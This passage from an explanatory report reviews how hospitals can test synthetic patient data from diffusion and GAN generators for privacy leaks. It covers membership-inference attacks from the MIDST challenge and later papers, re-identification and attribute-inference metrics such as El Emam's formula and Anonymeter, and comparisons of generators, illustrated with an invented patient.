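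The high scores came from an attacker with unusually good information. The neural network was trained on a fifth of the target model's own records, labelled with their true membership, whereas an attacker normally knows the members only of shadow models. For the shoppers, the attack found 75% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% and 56% at 0.1%. The 56% figure is rough because the test had fewer than 1,000 non-members, and 0.1% of them is about one person.

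Cheng and Bahmani also found that training-set size had a large effect on the attack's success. With 27,000 credit-card records, the attack identified 6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they cut the training set to about 11,100 records, the same size as the shopper training set, it identified 94%. The invented hospital has only 8,000 training patients, so low attack success on much larger tables is weak evidence that its records would be safe.

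This version of the attack leaves out TabDDPM's categorical columns because the t-error applies only to columns with Gaussian noise. That is a drawback for medical data. Ines's type 1 diabetes and sarcoidosis are both recorded in categorical columns, so the test would not measure the errors in the columns that make her record unusual.

### The MIDST challenge

The largest public test of these methods was the MIDST competition, which the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, ran from December 2024 to February 2025. In its four tracks, participants attacked models that generate single tables or linked tables, with white-box or black-box access to each (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026, *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*). The models were TabDDPM and TabSyn for single tables and ClavaDDPM for linked ones.

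The data came from Berka, a public set of eight tables from a Czech bank with over 5,300 clients and about a million transactions. Each model was trained on 20,000 rows of the transaction table, plus the corresponding records from the other tables in the linked tracks. For each type of generator, participants received 30 models with known training records to develop their attacks on. They then had to identify the training records, or members, of 20 more models in a practice round and 20 in the final, where exactly half of the candidate records were members. According to Vector Institute's *Announcing the Winners of the MIDST Challenge!*, training the 450 models the organizers supplied took about 1,500 GPU hours.

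The challenge drew 71 participants and more than 700 submissions. The organizers ranked attacks by the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 10%, so guessing would score 10%. Wu and colleagues won all four tracks with the loss-based attack:

| Track | Generators | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single table, white-box | TabDDPM, TabSyn | 46% | 39% |
| Single table, black-box | TabDDPM, TabSyn | 25% | 22% |
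| Linked tables, white-box | ClavaDDPM | 35% | None clearly above chance |
| Linked tables, black-box | ClavaDDPM | 23% | 20% |

Suppose these rates held for the invented hospital, and an attacker knew that Ines was one of its 20,000 diabetes patients, 40% of whom are in the training set. If the white-box attack flagged her, the probability that she was a member would rise from 40% to 75%. If the black-box attack flagged her, it would rise to 63%. Each attack would miss most members and wrongly flag one non-member in ten.

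The white-box runner-up on single tables used gradients, the changes a record would cause to the model's weights in training. These changes differ between members and non-members. The runner-up reached 39% using a different signal from the winner's, which makes it less likely that the winning result was a quirk of one method.

The best white-box score was 11 points lower for linked tables than for single tables. The organizers had expected it to be at least as high, because an attacker could ignore the extra tables and use the single-table attack. Wu and colleagues trained their membership network on 800 records per model for ClavaDDPM instead of 6,000, which may have weakened it. But the plain loss also predicted membership less well for ClavaDDPM, with an AUROC of 0.62 at step 50 compared with 0.67 for TabDDPM, so the ClavaDDPM models themselves may have leaked less.

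### Predicting hidden values and combining attacks

*MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack that came second on linked tables in the black-box track. It doesn't need a diffusion model to stand in for the target. The attacker hides one of Ines's values, such as her HbA1c, and uses a model trained on the synthetic table to predict it from her other 39 values. The attacker repeats this for every column to build a profile of the prediction errors. If the generator memorized her record, her values should be easier to predict than a non-member's. The attacker uses shadow models to train a classifier to recognize error profiles typical of members.

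German and colleagues trained this classifier on 25 of the MIDST models with known members and tested it on the other five. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it found 22.0% of members for ClavaDDPM, 20.4% for TabDDPM and 15.0% for TabSyn. Wu and colleagues' attack did slightly better on ClavaDDPM (22.4%) and clearly better on TabDDPM (24.9%). German and colleagues' figures are probably a little high, because they chose the best of several versions using the same five models. In the competition, where they could not do this, their attack scored 20%.

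A hospital could run much of this test with little extra work, because it may already have trained models on synthetic data to predict each column from the others as a measure of fidelity. It can apply these models to both the training patients and the held-out ones and compare the errors. The full attack takes more work because the shadow models must have the same architecture as the target.

The runner-up among black-box attacks on single tables, from a team called CITADEL & UQAM, combined the target record's distances to the synthetic rows, the density ratio from DOMIAS, and RMIA, which uses shadow models to compare the target's likelihood with that of other records. A classifier learned how to weigh these three components. Zamanlooy and colleagues tested each component separately and found that none had much success. A hospital that tried only one of them could therefore have concluded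 that its table leaked almost nothing.

Ward and Wang (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, found the same problem more widely. No attack was best across all generators and datasets, and combinations were more reliable than any single attack. An attacker has to choose without knowing which attack will work, whereas a hospital auditing its own generator knows which records were used in training and can try every attack. The highest of many scores will be somewhat inflated by chance, however.

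### Using linked tables

None of the MIDST entries made real use of the links between tables, but the attack in *FERMI* (Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues, 2026) does. It assumes the attacker has linked records for other people, perhaps from an earlier breach, but only a single row for the target. With hospital data, the attacker might have the prescriptions and laboratory results of many patients but, for Ines, only her row from the patient table.

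The attacker trains two sets of shadow models, one on the target table alone and the other on a merged table that adds columns from the linked tables. Each set produces a list of losses for every record whose membership is known. The merged-table losses separate members from non-members better, so the attacker trains a neural network to estimate them from the single-table losses. To infer whether a patient's record was in the training data, the attacker computes its single-table losses, converts them with this network and passes the result to a membership classifier.

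The conversion can't add any information about Ines, because it uses only her single-table losses. Mahyar and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the conversion makes the information easier for a classifier to use. To check that the improvement didn't come from the extra network, they trained the same network on TabDDPM to reproduce the single-table losses instead, and the improvement disappeared.

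They tested the attack on the Berka transactions, grocery orders from Instacart and Californian census records. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 10%, with white-box access and one level of linked tables:

| Data | Generator | Single-table losses | FERMI | Generator trained on merged table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berka | TabDDPM | 39% | 50% | 77% |
| | TabDiff | 26% | 38% | 46% |
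| | TabSyn | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| Instacart | TabDDPM | 81% | 89% | Over 99% |
| | TabDiff | 18% | 23% | 24% |
| | TabSyn | 11% | 13% | 17% |
| California | TabDDPM | 64% | 72% | 99% |
| | TabDiff | 51% | 75% | 87% |
| | TabSyn | 11% | 14% | 14% |

In a black-box test of TabDDPM on the Californian data, FERMI raised the share from 35% to 42%. Both figures are averages over five target models, each with about 100 members and 100 non-members, so differences of a few points mean little.

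The last column may matter most to hospitals, because they often merge linked tables before training a generator, as in the public diabetes dataset. In this column, the generator was trained on the merged table instead of a single table, and the attacker has the target's merged record. For TabDDPM, generators trained on merged tables leaked far more than single-table ones on all three datasets, probably because extra columns make each row more distinctive and so easier to memorize. A hospital should therefore test the merged table it used, and has a reason to leave out columns that researchers don't need.

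### Is TabSyn more private, or harder to test?

Attacks on TabSyn, which runs its diffusion in the latent space of an autoencoder, perform close to chance in every row of that table. MIDST participants who attacked both single-table generators also scored higher on TabDDPM than on TabSyn. Cheng and Bahmani measured an AUROC below 0.51 for TabSyn, even with the smaller training set that made TabDDPM so vulnerable.

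Mahyar and colleagues found that a simple classifier could hardly tell TabSyn's rows from real ones, with an accuracy of 51% to 52%, so poor data doesn't explain TabSyn's low leakage. They suggest that the autoencoder compresses away the details of individual records before the diffusion model can memorize them. They also attribute TabDiff's low leakage on Instacart to its design, but this is less convincing because the same classifier recognized TabDiff's rows 74% of the time. TabDiff may have leaked little because it had not learned the data well.

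The loss-based tests of TabSyn also have weaknesses. Cheng and Bahmani used the equations for a diffusion process that shrinks the record as it adds noise, but TabSyn adds noise without shrinking the record. They may have given the network inputs unlike any in its training. This could explain why errors were slightly larger for members than for non-members at every step, the opposite of what the attack assumes. Mahyar and colleagues used noise levels suited to TabSyn and still could barely tell members from non-members, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Both tests measured only the diffusion model's error. TabSyn's autoencoder was trained on the same people's records, and neither test checked whether it reconstructed members' records more accurately than those of non-members.

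MIA-EPT, however, found 15% of TabSyn's members from the synthetic table alone. In *Synth-MIA*, a benchmark of 48 public datasets, the best output-based attack on each dataset found an average of 18.6% of members for TabSyn and 15.6% for TabDDPM. At a false-positive rate of zero, the figures were 4.3% and 2.7%. These results give no sign that TabSyn is safer than TabDDPM. Picking the best of many attacks inflates the numbers for both generators, though, and the results varied widely between datasets. The benchmark also used each program's default settings, so the difference may come from how thoroughly the models were trained.

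Anyone who has the model can generate a table and run black-box attacks on it, so a good white-box attack should find at least as much leakage as a black-box one. If black-box attacks find leakage in TabSyn and white-box attacks find almost none, the white-box attacks are missing something. Latent diffusion probably hides the signal that makes white-box attacks work so well on TabDDPM, but it may not leak less overall. Zamanlooy and colleagues call strong attacks on latent diffusion models an open problem, and Mahyar and colleagues leave them to future work. Until such attacks exist, a hospital that uses TabSyn should rely on several black-box attacks on its output and give little weight to a loss-based result that shows little leakage.

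### From bank transactions to patient records

Most of this evidence comes from banking, shopping and census data. The Berka transaction table has only eight columns, and many transactions resemble one another. A hospital table with 40 columns has far more unusual combinations of values, which could make individual patients easier to detect. It also has more categorical columns, so attacks that use only the loss on numerical columns will miss more.

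MIDST also tested whether a particular transaction was in the training data, whereas each row in the invented hospital's table is a patient, so detecting a row means detecting a person. With 20,000 transactions per model and about 5,300 clients, a random sample would include at least one transaction from most clients. The attacks therefore show that the models retained details of single rows, but not that an attacker could learn who the bank's clients were. If a table has one row per visit, an attacker might combine weak evidence from several visits by the same patient, which MIDST did not test.

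Zamanlooy and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on hospital data, using the public diabetes dataset. The winning MIDST attack succeeded against both ClavaDDPM and TabDiff, and the ensemble succeeded against ClavaDDPM, the only model they tried it on. The method therefore carries over to a wide medical table, although their results concern hospital stays rather than patients.

In a newer comparison, *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records*, Shu, Knight and colleagues (2026) trained generators on about 245,000 visits to a Boston hospital and 936,000 visits to Duke Health in North Carolina, splitting the data by patient. Membership attacks performed at or barely above chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.51 for TabSyn, TabDiff and ScoEHR, another diffusion model. But Shu and colleagues used the same type of attack on GANs, which have no diffusion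 loss, so it was not the kind of attack that won MIDST.

The low leakage from TabSyn and TabDiff may also reflect how little the models learned. On the Duke data, classifiers trained on their output had an AUROC at least 0.37 lower than classifiers trained on real records, so at most 0.63. ScoEHR is a better example of low leakage because its records were also useful. When Shu and colleagues grouped the Duke measurements into categories, ScoEHR's records were almost as good as real ones for predicting diagnoses, with an AUROC 0.004 lower, and the membership attack did no better than guessing. A loss-based attack would be a stronger test of ScoEHR's privacy.

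Their own model, EHRDiB, also works in a latent space, but it starts each synthetic visit from part of a real one. On the Boston data, when the average share of the real visit's variables given to the model rose from 20% to 50%, the attack's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.60. The leakage probably comes largely from these real values, not only from what the network memorized in training. Working in a latent space therefore doesn't protect patients if the model is given their real data again when it generates synthetic records.

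A hospital doesn't have to build these attacks itself, because Vector Institute's *MIDST Toolkit* includes many based on the most successful entries. It should run the tests on its own generator and patient records. Leakage varied so much between datasets, even for the same type of model, that a score from bank data can't replace one from the hospital's own data.

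## Testing for re-identification and for disclosure of sensitive attributes

An attacker who already knows that Ines has diabetes learns little from finding out that she is among the 8,000 training patients. Her neighbours and colleagues are more likely to want to know what else is in her record, such as whether she has ever been diagnosed with depression. Tests for this kind of attack assume that the attacker knows a few quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex and postcode, and tries to infer the rest of her record from the synthetic table.

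### A match that teaches the attacker something

*Should we synthesize more than we need* treats synthetic data as protected against identity disclosure by design, because no synthetic row belongs to a real person. El Emam, Mosquera and Bass (2020), in *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data*, disagree, because an overfitted generator can produce rows that lead back to real people. Their test links a synthetic row to a person when the row has the same quasi-identifiers as a training record and that record has the same quasi-identifiers as someone in the population.

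A match counts only if the attacker learns something true from it. In one toy example, the population has one North African and one European, both in the training data, and the synthetic table has one row for each origin. The synthetic North African earns $100,000 and the real one $95,000, so an attacker who makes the match learns roughly the right income. The synthetic European earns $110,000 but the real one earns only $70,000, so an attacker who matches that row to the right person learns a false income.

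For $n$ training records from a population of $N$ people, the risk is

$$\max\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{I_s R_s \lambda'_s}{f_s},\ \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{I_s R_s \lambda'_s}{F_s}\right).$$

Here $f_s$ is the number of training records with the same quasi-identifiers as record $s$, and $F_s$ is the number of people in the population who share them. $I_s$ is 1 if at least one synthetic row matches record $s$ and 0 otherwise. $R_s$ is 1 if the attacker learns something new from the match. The left-hand sum describes an attacker who picks someone from the population and looks for that person in the data, while the right-hand sum describes an attacker who picks a record and looks for the person it belongs to.

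The factor $\lambda'_s$ allows for errors in the data and for matches that an attacker can't confirm. In earlier attacks, attackers could verify only 23% of suspected matches, and on average, 4.26% of values in health data are wrong. With $k$ quasi-identifiers, these averages give $\lambda = 0.23 \times (1-0.0426)^k$. To be cautious, El Emam and colleagues use the midpoint between $\lambda$ and 1, which is about 0.60 for three quasi-identifiers.

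Suppose four of the hospital's 20,000 diabetes patients are 71-year-old women from Ines's postcode area. If a synthetic row matches Ines and reveals something new about her, her term in the right-hand sum is 0.60 / 4, or 0.15.

Whether a match reveals something new depends on the other columns. A categorical column meets the test if the synthetic value equals the patient's own and $1-p > \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of patients with that value. The inequality simplifies to $p<0.5$, meaning that fewer than half of the patients have the value. El Emam and colleagues set $R_s$ to 1 if at least 5% of the sensitive columns meet the test, so two are enough when there are 37.

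The rule for numbers is less convincing because it overstates what an attacker learns about unusual patients. It multiplies the gap between the real and synthetic values by the share of patients in the same cluster of values, then counts the value as learned if the result is below roughly one standard deviation. If only 5% of patients are in Ines's HbA1c cluster, a synthetic value up to about 20 standard deviations from hers would count as correct.

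El Emam and colleagues tested synthetic versions of 64,490 Washington state hospital records and 20,045 Canadian COVID-19 cases. They generated the synthetic data with a chain of decision trees, where each tree predicts one column from the columns before it.

| Data | Risk with real records | Risk with synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Washington hospitals | 0.098 | 0.0197 |
| Canadian COVID-19 cases | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

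The synthetic tables cut the risk about fivefold and fourfold, and both were well below the threshold of 0.09. The figure for the real Washington records agrees with an attack in which a researcher correctly matched 8 of 81 people, or 9.9%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The attack gives the formula some support on real records, but no similar attack has tested it on the synthetic ones.

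The 0.09 threshold comes from rules for releasing clinical trial data. *A method for generating synthetic longitudinal health data* explains that it corresponds to a smallest group of 11 people, since 1/11 is about 0.09. If the threshold applied to each patient, everyone would share their quasi-identifiers with at least ten others. But El Emam and colleagues compare it with the average risk over all records. Suppose 240 of the hospital's 8,000 training patients are unique in the population, and each has a matching synthetic row that reveals something new. If no other patient is at risk, the score is 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.018, a fifth of the threshold.

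The test also has no control group, so the score includes synthetic rows that match a patient's quasi-identifiers and two sensitive values by chance. The hospital can estimate the effect of these matches by recomputing the score with the held-out patients in place of the training patients. El Emam later co-wrote the consensus paper with Pilgram and colleagues, which states that no existing measure of identity disclosure is meaningful for synthetic data.

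### Singling out, linking and inferring

Anonymeter, a free program, includes a control group in each of its three tests. *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Boenisch and colleagues, 2022) bases these tests on criteria that the Article 29 Working Party, an official European advisory group, published in 2014 for judging whether data are anonymous.

| European criterion | What the attacker has | A successful guess in the hospital's data |
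|---|---|---|
| Singling out: isolating one person's record | The synthetic table | Exactly one patient is a woman of 71 or over with type 1 diabetes and sarcoidosis |
| Linkability: connecting records of the same person | The table and two files with different columns | Ines's entries in both files have the same nearest synthetic row |
| Inference: deducing an unknown value | The table and some of the patient's values | The synthetic row nearest to Ines shows her true depression status |

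To test for singling out, the program picks a random synthetic row and a random set of columns and turns the values into a description. It keeps the description only if exactly one synthetic row fits it, which was true of about 24% of descriptions in the experiments. It then counts how many of the kept descriptions fit exactly one training patient and how many fit exactly one held-out patient. A description is more likely to fit nobody in a small group, so Giomi and colleagues apply a correction when the groups differ in size. The invented hospital has 8,000 patients in each group, so no correction is needed.

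The linkability test simulates an attacker who has two files, such as a pharmacy's and an employer's, and wants to know which entries belong to the same person. It checks only correct pairs, so the score doesn't show how many wrong pairs the attacker would also link.

In all three tests, the program attacks both training and held-out patients. If $r_{\text{train}}$ and $r_{\text{control}}$ are the success rates for the two groups, the risk is

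$$R=\frac{r_{\text{train}}-r_{\text{control}}}{1-r_{\text{control}}}.$$

Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are right for training patients and 80 of 100 for held-out patients. General patterns explain 80 of the successes for training patients. The other 10 are half of the 20 guesses that general patterns would get wrong, so $R$ is 0.5. The program also makes random guesses and discards any attack that does no better, because the failure of a badly designed attack would otherwise look like good privacy.

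Giomi and colleagues checked the tests by mixing real training records into a table of other real records. Once the attacker knew 10 to 20 columns, the measured risk generally matched the share of training records in the mixture. The exception was linkability risk, which stayed at or below 20% on a census dataset with 15 columns even when training records made up much of the table, probably because many people looked alike in so few columns.

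For synthetic data from CTGAN, linkability was the lowest of the three risks on every dataset, at 0.001 to 0.003, compared with 0.010 to 0.029 for inference and 0.003 to 0.055 for singling out. Giomi and colleagues conclude that synthetic data doesn't preserve links to individuals. This is one of their main findings and may be true, but the evidence for it is weaker because the test could also miss links that exist when the table is narrow. All of these risks are averages that include attackers with very little information, so a well-informed attacker could do better.

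Singling out a patient is also not the same as re-identifying them, because a patient who is unique among 8,000 may match several others in the wider population. Pilgram and colleagues point out that a held-out group is unlikely to show whether such matches exist, because the result depends on how much of the population the group covers.

### A fact about the population or a fact about Ines

The control group matters most when testing inference, because good medical data are supposed to support accurate guesses. Suppose the hospital tests an attacker who knows each patient's age, sex and type of diabetes, and uses the nearest synthetic row to guess the values in three other columns. The table shows how often the guesses are right.

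| Unknown value | Giving everyone the commonest answer | Held-out patients | Training patients | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 70% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Depression | 88% | 88% | 91% | 0.25 |
| Smoking status | 50% | 38% | 44% | 0.10 |

The attacker guesses Ines's blood pressure well, but does equally well for held-out patients. The attacker has therefore learned a fact about the population from the synthetic table, not about Ines in particular.

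Depression is different, even though the gap is only three percentage points. If the attacker were only as accurate on the training patients as on the held-out patients, it would be wrong about 960 of the 8,000 training patients. It is actually wrong about 720, so the synthetic records disclose the correct answer for about 240 people. A gap of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance with 8,000 patients in each group, but it easily could be with 200.

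Smoking status has three possible values, so the attacker does better than the 33% expected from random guessing, and Anonymeter would accept the attack as valid. But an attacker who ignored the synthetic table and guessed the most common answer for everyone would be right more often. Pilgram's panel recommends treating higher accuracy on training patients than on held-out patients as unacceptable only if the guesses are also accurate enough in absolute terms. By that standard, the smoking result is not a harmful disclosure, but it is still a sign that the generator has retained something about individuals, and the hospital should find out what it retained.

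These percentages are averages, so they can't show whether Ines is one of the 240. To find out, the hospital could compare how often her depression status can be inferred from shadow models trained with and without her record. This takes far more computation than using held-out patients, so it is practical only for a few patients.

### Neighbours, predictors and missing controls

Many published tests of attribute inference lack this control. Yan and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour attack in their benchmark of GANs. The attacker knew each patient's demographics and which of the 256 most common diagnoses the patient had, found the most similar synthetic row, and copied its other values as guesses. The riskiest generator scored 0.152 on a weighted average, mostly of F1 scores. Yan and colleagues call this low because it is less than a third.

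One of the benchmark's results suggests that the inference risk score doesn't measure leakage well. The benchmark's crude generator draws each column separately, so a matching row reveals nothing about a patient's other diagnoses except how common they are. This generator should have had the lowest inference risk, but at each medical centre one of the GANs scored lower. Much of the score probably reflects differences in how often guesses are right by chance.

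An attacker can also train a predictor on the whole synthetic table instead of copying a single row. This suits longitudinal records, where a sequence of diagnoses may reveal the sensitive attribute. Achterberg and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on synthetic histories of heart patients, then used it to predict the age, gender and race of real patients. When it predicted one attribute at a time, its age predictions were off by more than 13 years on average, and its gender predictions were correct 56% of the time. Its race predictions were correct 75% to 76% of the time, little better than predicting "white" for everyone.

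Achterberg and colleagues conclude that the risk is low. That conclusion is reasonable for gender and race, even without a held-out control, because guesses that hardly beat a trivial answer disclose little on average. The age result is harder to interpret without knowing the error from guessing the average age every time. A greater limitation is that the study targeted age, gender and race, which an attacker usually knows already, and didn't test whether the synthetic histories gave away a diagnosis. It also grouped diagnoses into broad chapters, such as circulatory diseases, which left the predictor with little information.

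Yoon, Mizrahi and colleagues (2023), in *EHR-Safe*, tested a GAN that generates patient histories, using two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. Each result has a benchmark:

| Test | MIMIC-III benchmark | MIMIC-III synthetic | eICU benchmark | eICU synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.489 |
| Re-identification | 0.049 | 0.061 | 0.068 | 0.085 |
| Guessing gender | 0.696 | 0.681 | 0.678 | 0.669 |
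| Guessing marital status | 0.628 | 0.620 | – | – |
| Guessing religion | 0.639 | 0.619 | – | – |

Yoon and colleagues describe the results as very close to ideal, but the benchmarks are not equally informative. The benchmark for membership is random guessing. The benchmark for re-identification is the score when held-out real records replace the synthetic ones, which is a proper control. The synthetic records scored about 25% higher than this control on both datasets. The absolute differences are small (0.012 and 0.017) and the published scores have no margins of error, but this is the only test in which the synthetic data did worse than the benchmark.

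The benchmark for attribute inference is a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the original data. Synthetic records helped an attacker slightly less than real records would have. This is weak evidence of privacy, because the real records are what the hospital is trying to protect. Comparing the attacker's success on training patients with its success on held-out patients would have been more informative.

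None of these three studies used a diffusion model, but the tests require only the synthetic table and real records, so they work for any generator. Nanevski and colleagues ran Anonymeter on a range of mostly medical datasets and included the diffusion model TabDiff. They also ran a second inference test, in which classifiers guess a few chosen columns and lower accuracy means better privacy. In a statistical summary of all their measures, the two inference tests varied in opposite directions along one of the two main dimensions. Much of that variation came from differences between datasets, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either test is wrong, but a hospital shouldn't assume that one can replace the other.

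### When an ordinary statistic harms someone

Subtracting the held-out baseline assumes that facts about the population are not a privacy problem. Some researchers reject this and argue for group privacy, the idea that groups as well as individuals can have a claim to privacy. Suppose the synthetic table shows that diabetes patients from one poor district have a high rate of alcohol dependence. An insurer could use this to raise premiums for everyone with diabetes in the district, including people who have never been to the hospital. The attack works equally well on training and held-out patients, so $R$ is zero. Removing Ines's record would not protect her either.

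Pilgram's panel recommends counting attribute disclosure only for people in the training data, because accurate predictions about everyone else can save lives. The panel accepts that those predictions can also cause harm, but leaves that harm to a broader ethical assessment.

This is a good reason to keep the two questions separate, but the second still matters. The panel consisted of thirteen technical experts and deliberately included no laypeople or members of ethics committees. Its near-unanimous agreement on this point is therefore good evidence about what a privacy metric can measure, but much weaker evidence about what patients would accept. The hospital can address both questions by reporting the accuracy for held-out patients alongside $R$. An ethics committee may accept 80% accuracy for high blood pressure but may well object to the same accuracy for alcohol dependence.

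### Passing one test and failing another

If guesses about a sensitive value are more accurate for patients in the training data, a correct guess is also evidence that the patient was in that data. An attacker who already knows who has depression could flag every patient whose depression status is guessed correctly from the synthetic table. In the hospital example, this flags 91% of members and 88% of non-members, so the attack is weak but better than chance. MIA-EPT, one of the successful attacks in the MIDST competition, works similarly but combines prediction errors from many columns. A membership test that checks only for close copies of whole rows could miss this leak.

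A synthetic table can also reveal that a patient was in the training data without disclosing anything else about them. For example, the generator might copy the hospital's only acromegaly diagnosis into a row whose other values are invented. Giomi and colleagues make a similar point about linkability. Linking a person to particular records implies that the person is in the dataset, but knowing this doesn't reveal which records to link.

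An attacker can learn something sensitive about a patient without singling her out. Suppose the training data include three 71-year-old women from the same rural hospital, all with depression, and the generator reproduces this pattern. Age, sex and hospital don't distinguish the three women from one another, so a singling-out test on those columns finds nothing. A colleague who knows that Ines is one of the three can still infer her diagnosis. Conversely, a patient with a rare combination of quasi-identifiers may be easy to match but have only common values in the other columns, so the match reveals little.

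In the benchmark by Yan and colleagues, generators that ranked badly for membership inference also tended to rank badly on El Emam's re-identification test, with a correlation of 0.88. Attribute inference correlated only weakly with both. These figures are rough because they come from six generators on two datasets, and the attribute inference test had no held-out control.

Results also depend on which columns the attacker knows, and knowing more columns doesn't always produce a higher score. In simulations by Pilgram and colleagues, membership attacks became less successful on average as the attacker used more columns, and they note that Giomi and colleagues saw something similar for attribute inference. Extra columns can lead a nearest-neighbour search to rows that resemble the patient in irrelevant ways. The hospital should therefore repeat the inference test for each sensitive column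 with several sets of known values, such as what a neighbour, an employer or a former nurse would know about Ines.

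## What comparisons of generators on patient data have found

Researchers who compare diffusion models with older generators on patient data mostly agree that diffusion models produce more useful records. They disagree about privacy, partly because they use different attacks and score them differently.

### TabDDPM on four health datasets

In 2023, Ceritli and colleagues compared TabDDPM, a diffusion model, with three older generators. The claim that diffusion models produce better patient records but protect patients' privacy less well goes back to this study. Two of the older generators, medGAN and corGAN, are GANs designed for medical records. The third is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress records into a few numbers and makes new records by decoding random numbers.

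The largest of Ceritli and colleagues' four datasets came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients in Boston. It recorded which of 1,071 diagnosis codes applied to each of more than 46,000 patients. The other three datasets were smaller, and each included an outcome to predict: diabetes (the Pima dataset, 768 people), liver disease (583 people) or stroke (5,110 people). For these three, the researchers trained seven types of prediction model on synthetic records and tested them on real ones. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

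| Training records | Pima diabetes | Liver disease | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| TabDDPM | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| medGAN | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| VAE | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| corGAN | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

TabDDPM's records were as good as real ones for predicting diabetes and liver disease, and almost as good for stroke. But the Pima diabetes test set had only about 115 people, so an AUROC of 0.79 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.09. Differences between generators are somewhat more reliable than this margin suggests, because every model was tested on the same people.

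Ranking the generators by accuracy would have given a different order. On the liver data, training on medGAN's records gave an accuracy of 73%, compared with 66% for TabDDPM's records and 65% for real ones. But 71% of the people in this dataset have liver disease, so a model that predicts the disease for everyone does about as well as one trained on medGAN's records.

Adding TabDDPM's records to the real ones also improved prediction on all three datasets. Ceritli and colleagues generated equal numbers of records for people with and without each disease, so some of the gain may have come from balancing the two groups. Repeating the rarer cases would also have balanced them, but they did not test this.

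The two privacy measures are the median distance from a synthetic row to its closest real record, and the F1 score of a membership attack that flags anyone whose record is within a set distance of a synthetic row. The table lists them in that order. A higher distance is supposed to be safer, as is a lower F1 score.

| Data | VAE | medGAN | corGAN | TabDDPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 4.0 / 0.127 | 1.4 / 0.408 | 2.2 / 0.237 | 2.4 / 0.291 |
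| Liver disease | 1,102 / 0.005 | 25 / 0.884 | 1,098 / 0.113 | 7 / 0.903 |
| Pima diabetes | 19 / 0.869 | 21 / 0.899 | 36 / 0.691 | 6 / 0.902 |
| Stroke | 4.5 / 0.001 | 2.1 / 0.902 | 2.3 / 0.711 | 1.6 / 0.898 |

Ceritli and colleagues concluded that TabDDPM was better than the other generators on everything except privacy, and that this confirmed a trade-off between privacy and utility. However, the results on MIMIC-III, the largest of the four datasets, don't show a consistent trade-off. There, medGAN did worse than TabDDPM on both privacy measures, and its records were also less faithful, with a maximum mean discrepancy of 0.0111 compared with 0.0002. The VAE had the best privacy scores and the second-best maximum mean discrepancy.

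The F1 scores near 0.90 on the small datasets probably don't measure leakage. Ceritli and colleagues used 70% of the records for training and 15% for testing. If the attack targeted all of these people, 82% of the targets were members, and an attacker who answered "member" every time would have an F1 of 0.903. The paper does not state the proportion of members among the targets, so this is an inference, but five of the scores for TabDDPM and medGAN are within 0.005 of that value. The attack may have labelled nearly everyone a member because nearly everyone had a synthetic row within the set distance. In contrast, the VAE's score of 0.001 on the stroke data means the attack found almost no members.

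The MIMIC-III scores are also hard to interpret, because the gap between TabDDPM and medGAN could come entirely from how many people the attack flagged. With the same mix of targets, flagging 18% of people at random would score about 0.29, and flagging 27% at random would score about 0.41.

The distances lack a held-out baseline and also have a problem with units. Ceritli and colleagues scaled the eight columns of the liver data to run from 0 to 1 before training. On that scale, two records can be at most about 2.8 apart, so a distance of 1,102 is almost certainly in the original units. Columns with large values, such as liver enzymes, would then dominate the distance, and a large change in a column with small values would hardly affect it.

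On the three small datasets, TabDDPM's rows were the closest to real people, as one would expect from realistic records. The results don't show whether those rows were closer to the people in the training data than to other people.

### Five generators against eight attacks

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Tabular Generative Models* (2024), Zhu, Pérez and colleagues used a wider range of attacks to compare TabDDPM with three GANs and a Gaussian copula, a statistical generator that models each column and the correlations between columns. They ran Anonymeter's three tests and five membership attacks. Two of the membership attacks used shadow models, two looked for close matches and one estimated the density of synthetic records.

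Only one of their four datasets concerned health. It covered 70,000 people and had 13 columns, mostly risk factors for cardiovascular disease. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100. The membership column gives the result of the most successful of the five attacks.

| Generator | Similar statistics | Hard to tell from real | Useful for prediction | Attribute risk | Membership risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
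| TabDDPM | 95 | 99 | 100 | 23 | 94 |
| ADS-GAN | 90 | 71 | 100 | 15 | 31 |
| CopulaGAN | 87 | 93 | 96 | 29 | 0 |
| CTGAN | 84 | 68 | 97 | 24 | 11 |
| Gaussian copula | 81 | 63 | 86 | 6 | 23 |

A membership risk of 94 means the attack was right 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On all four datasets, TabDDPM had the highest membership risk and came first or joint first on all three quality scores. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe tabular diffusion as producing the best data but being highly vulnerable to membership inference.

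The scores depended heavily on the attack. On the cardiovascular data, the two attacks that looked for close matches scored 3 and 0 against TabDDPM, and the density attack scored 14. One of the two shadow-model attacks also scored 0. The 94 came entirely from the other shadow-model attack, which summarizes each synthetic table by how often each value appears in each column.

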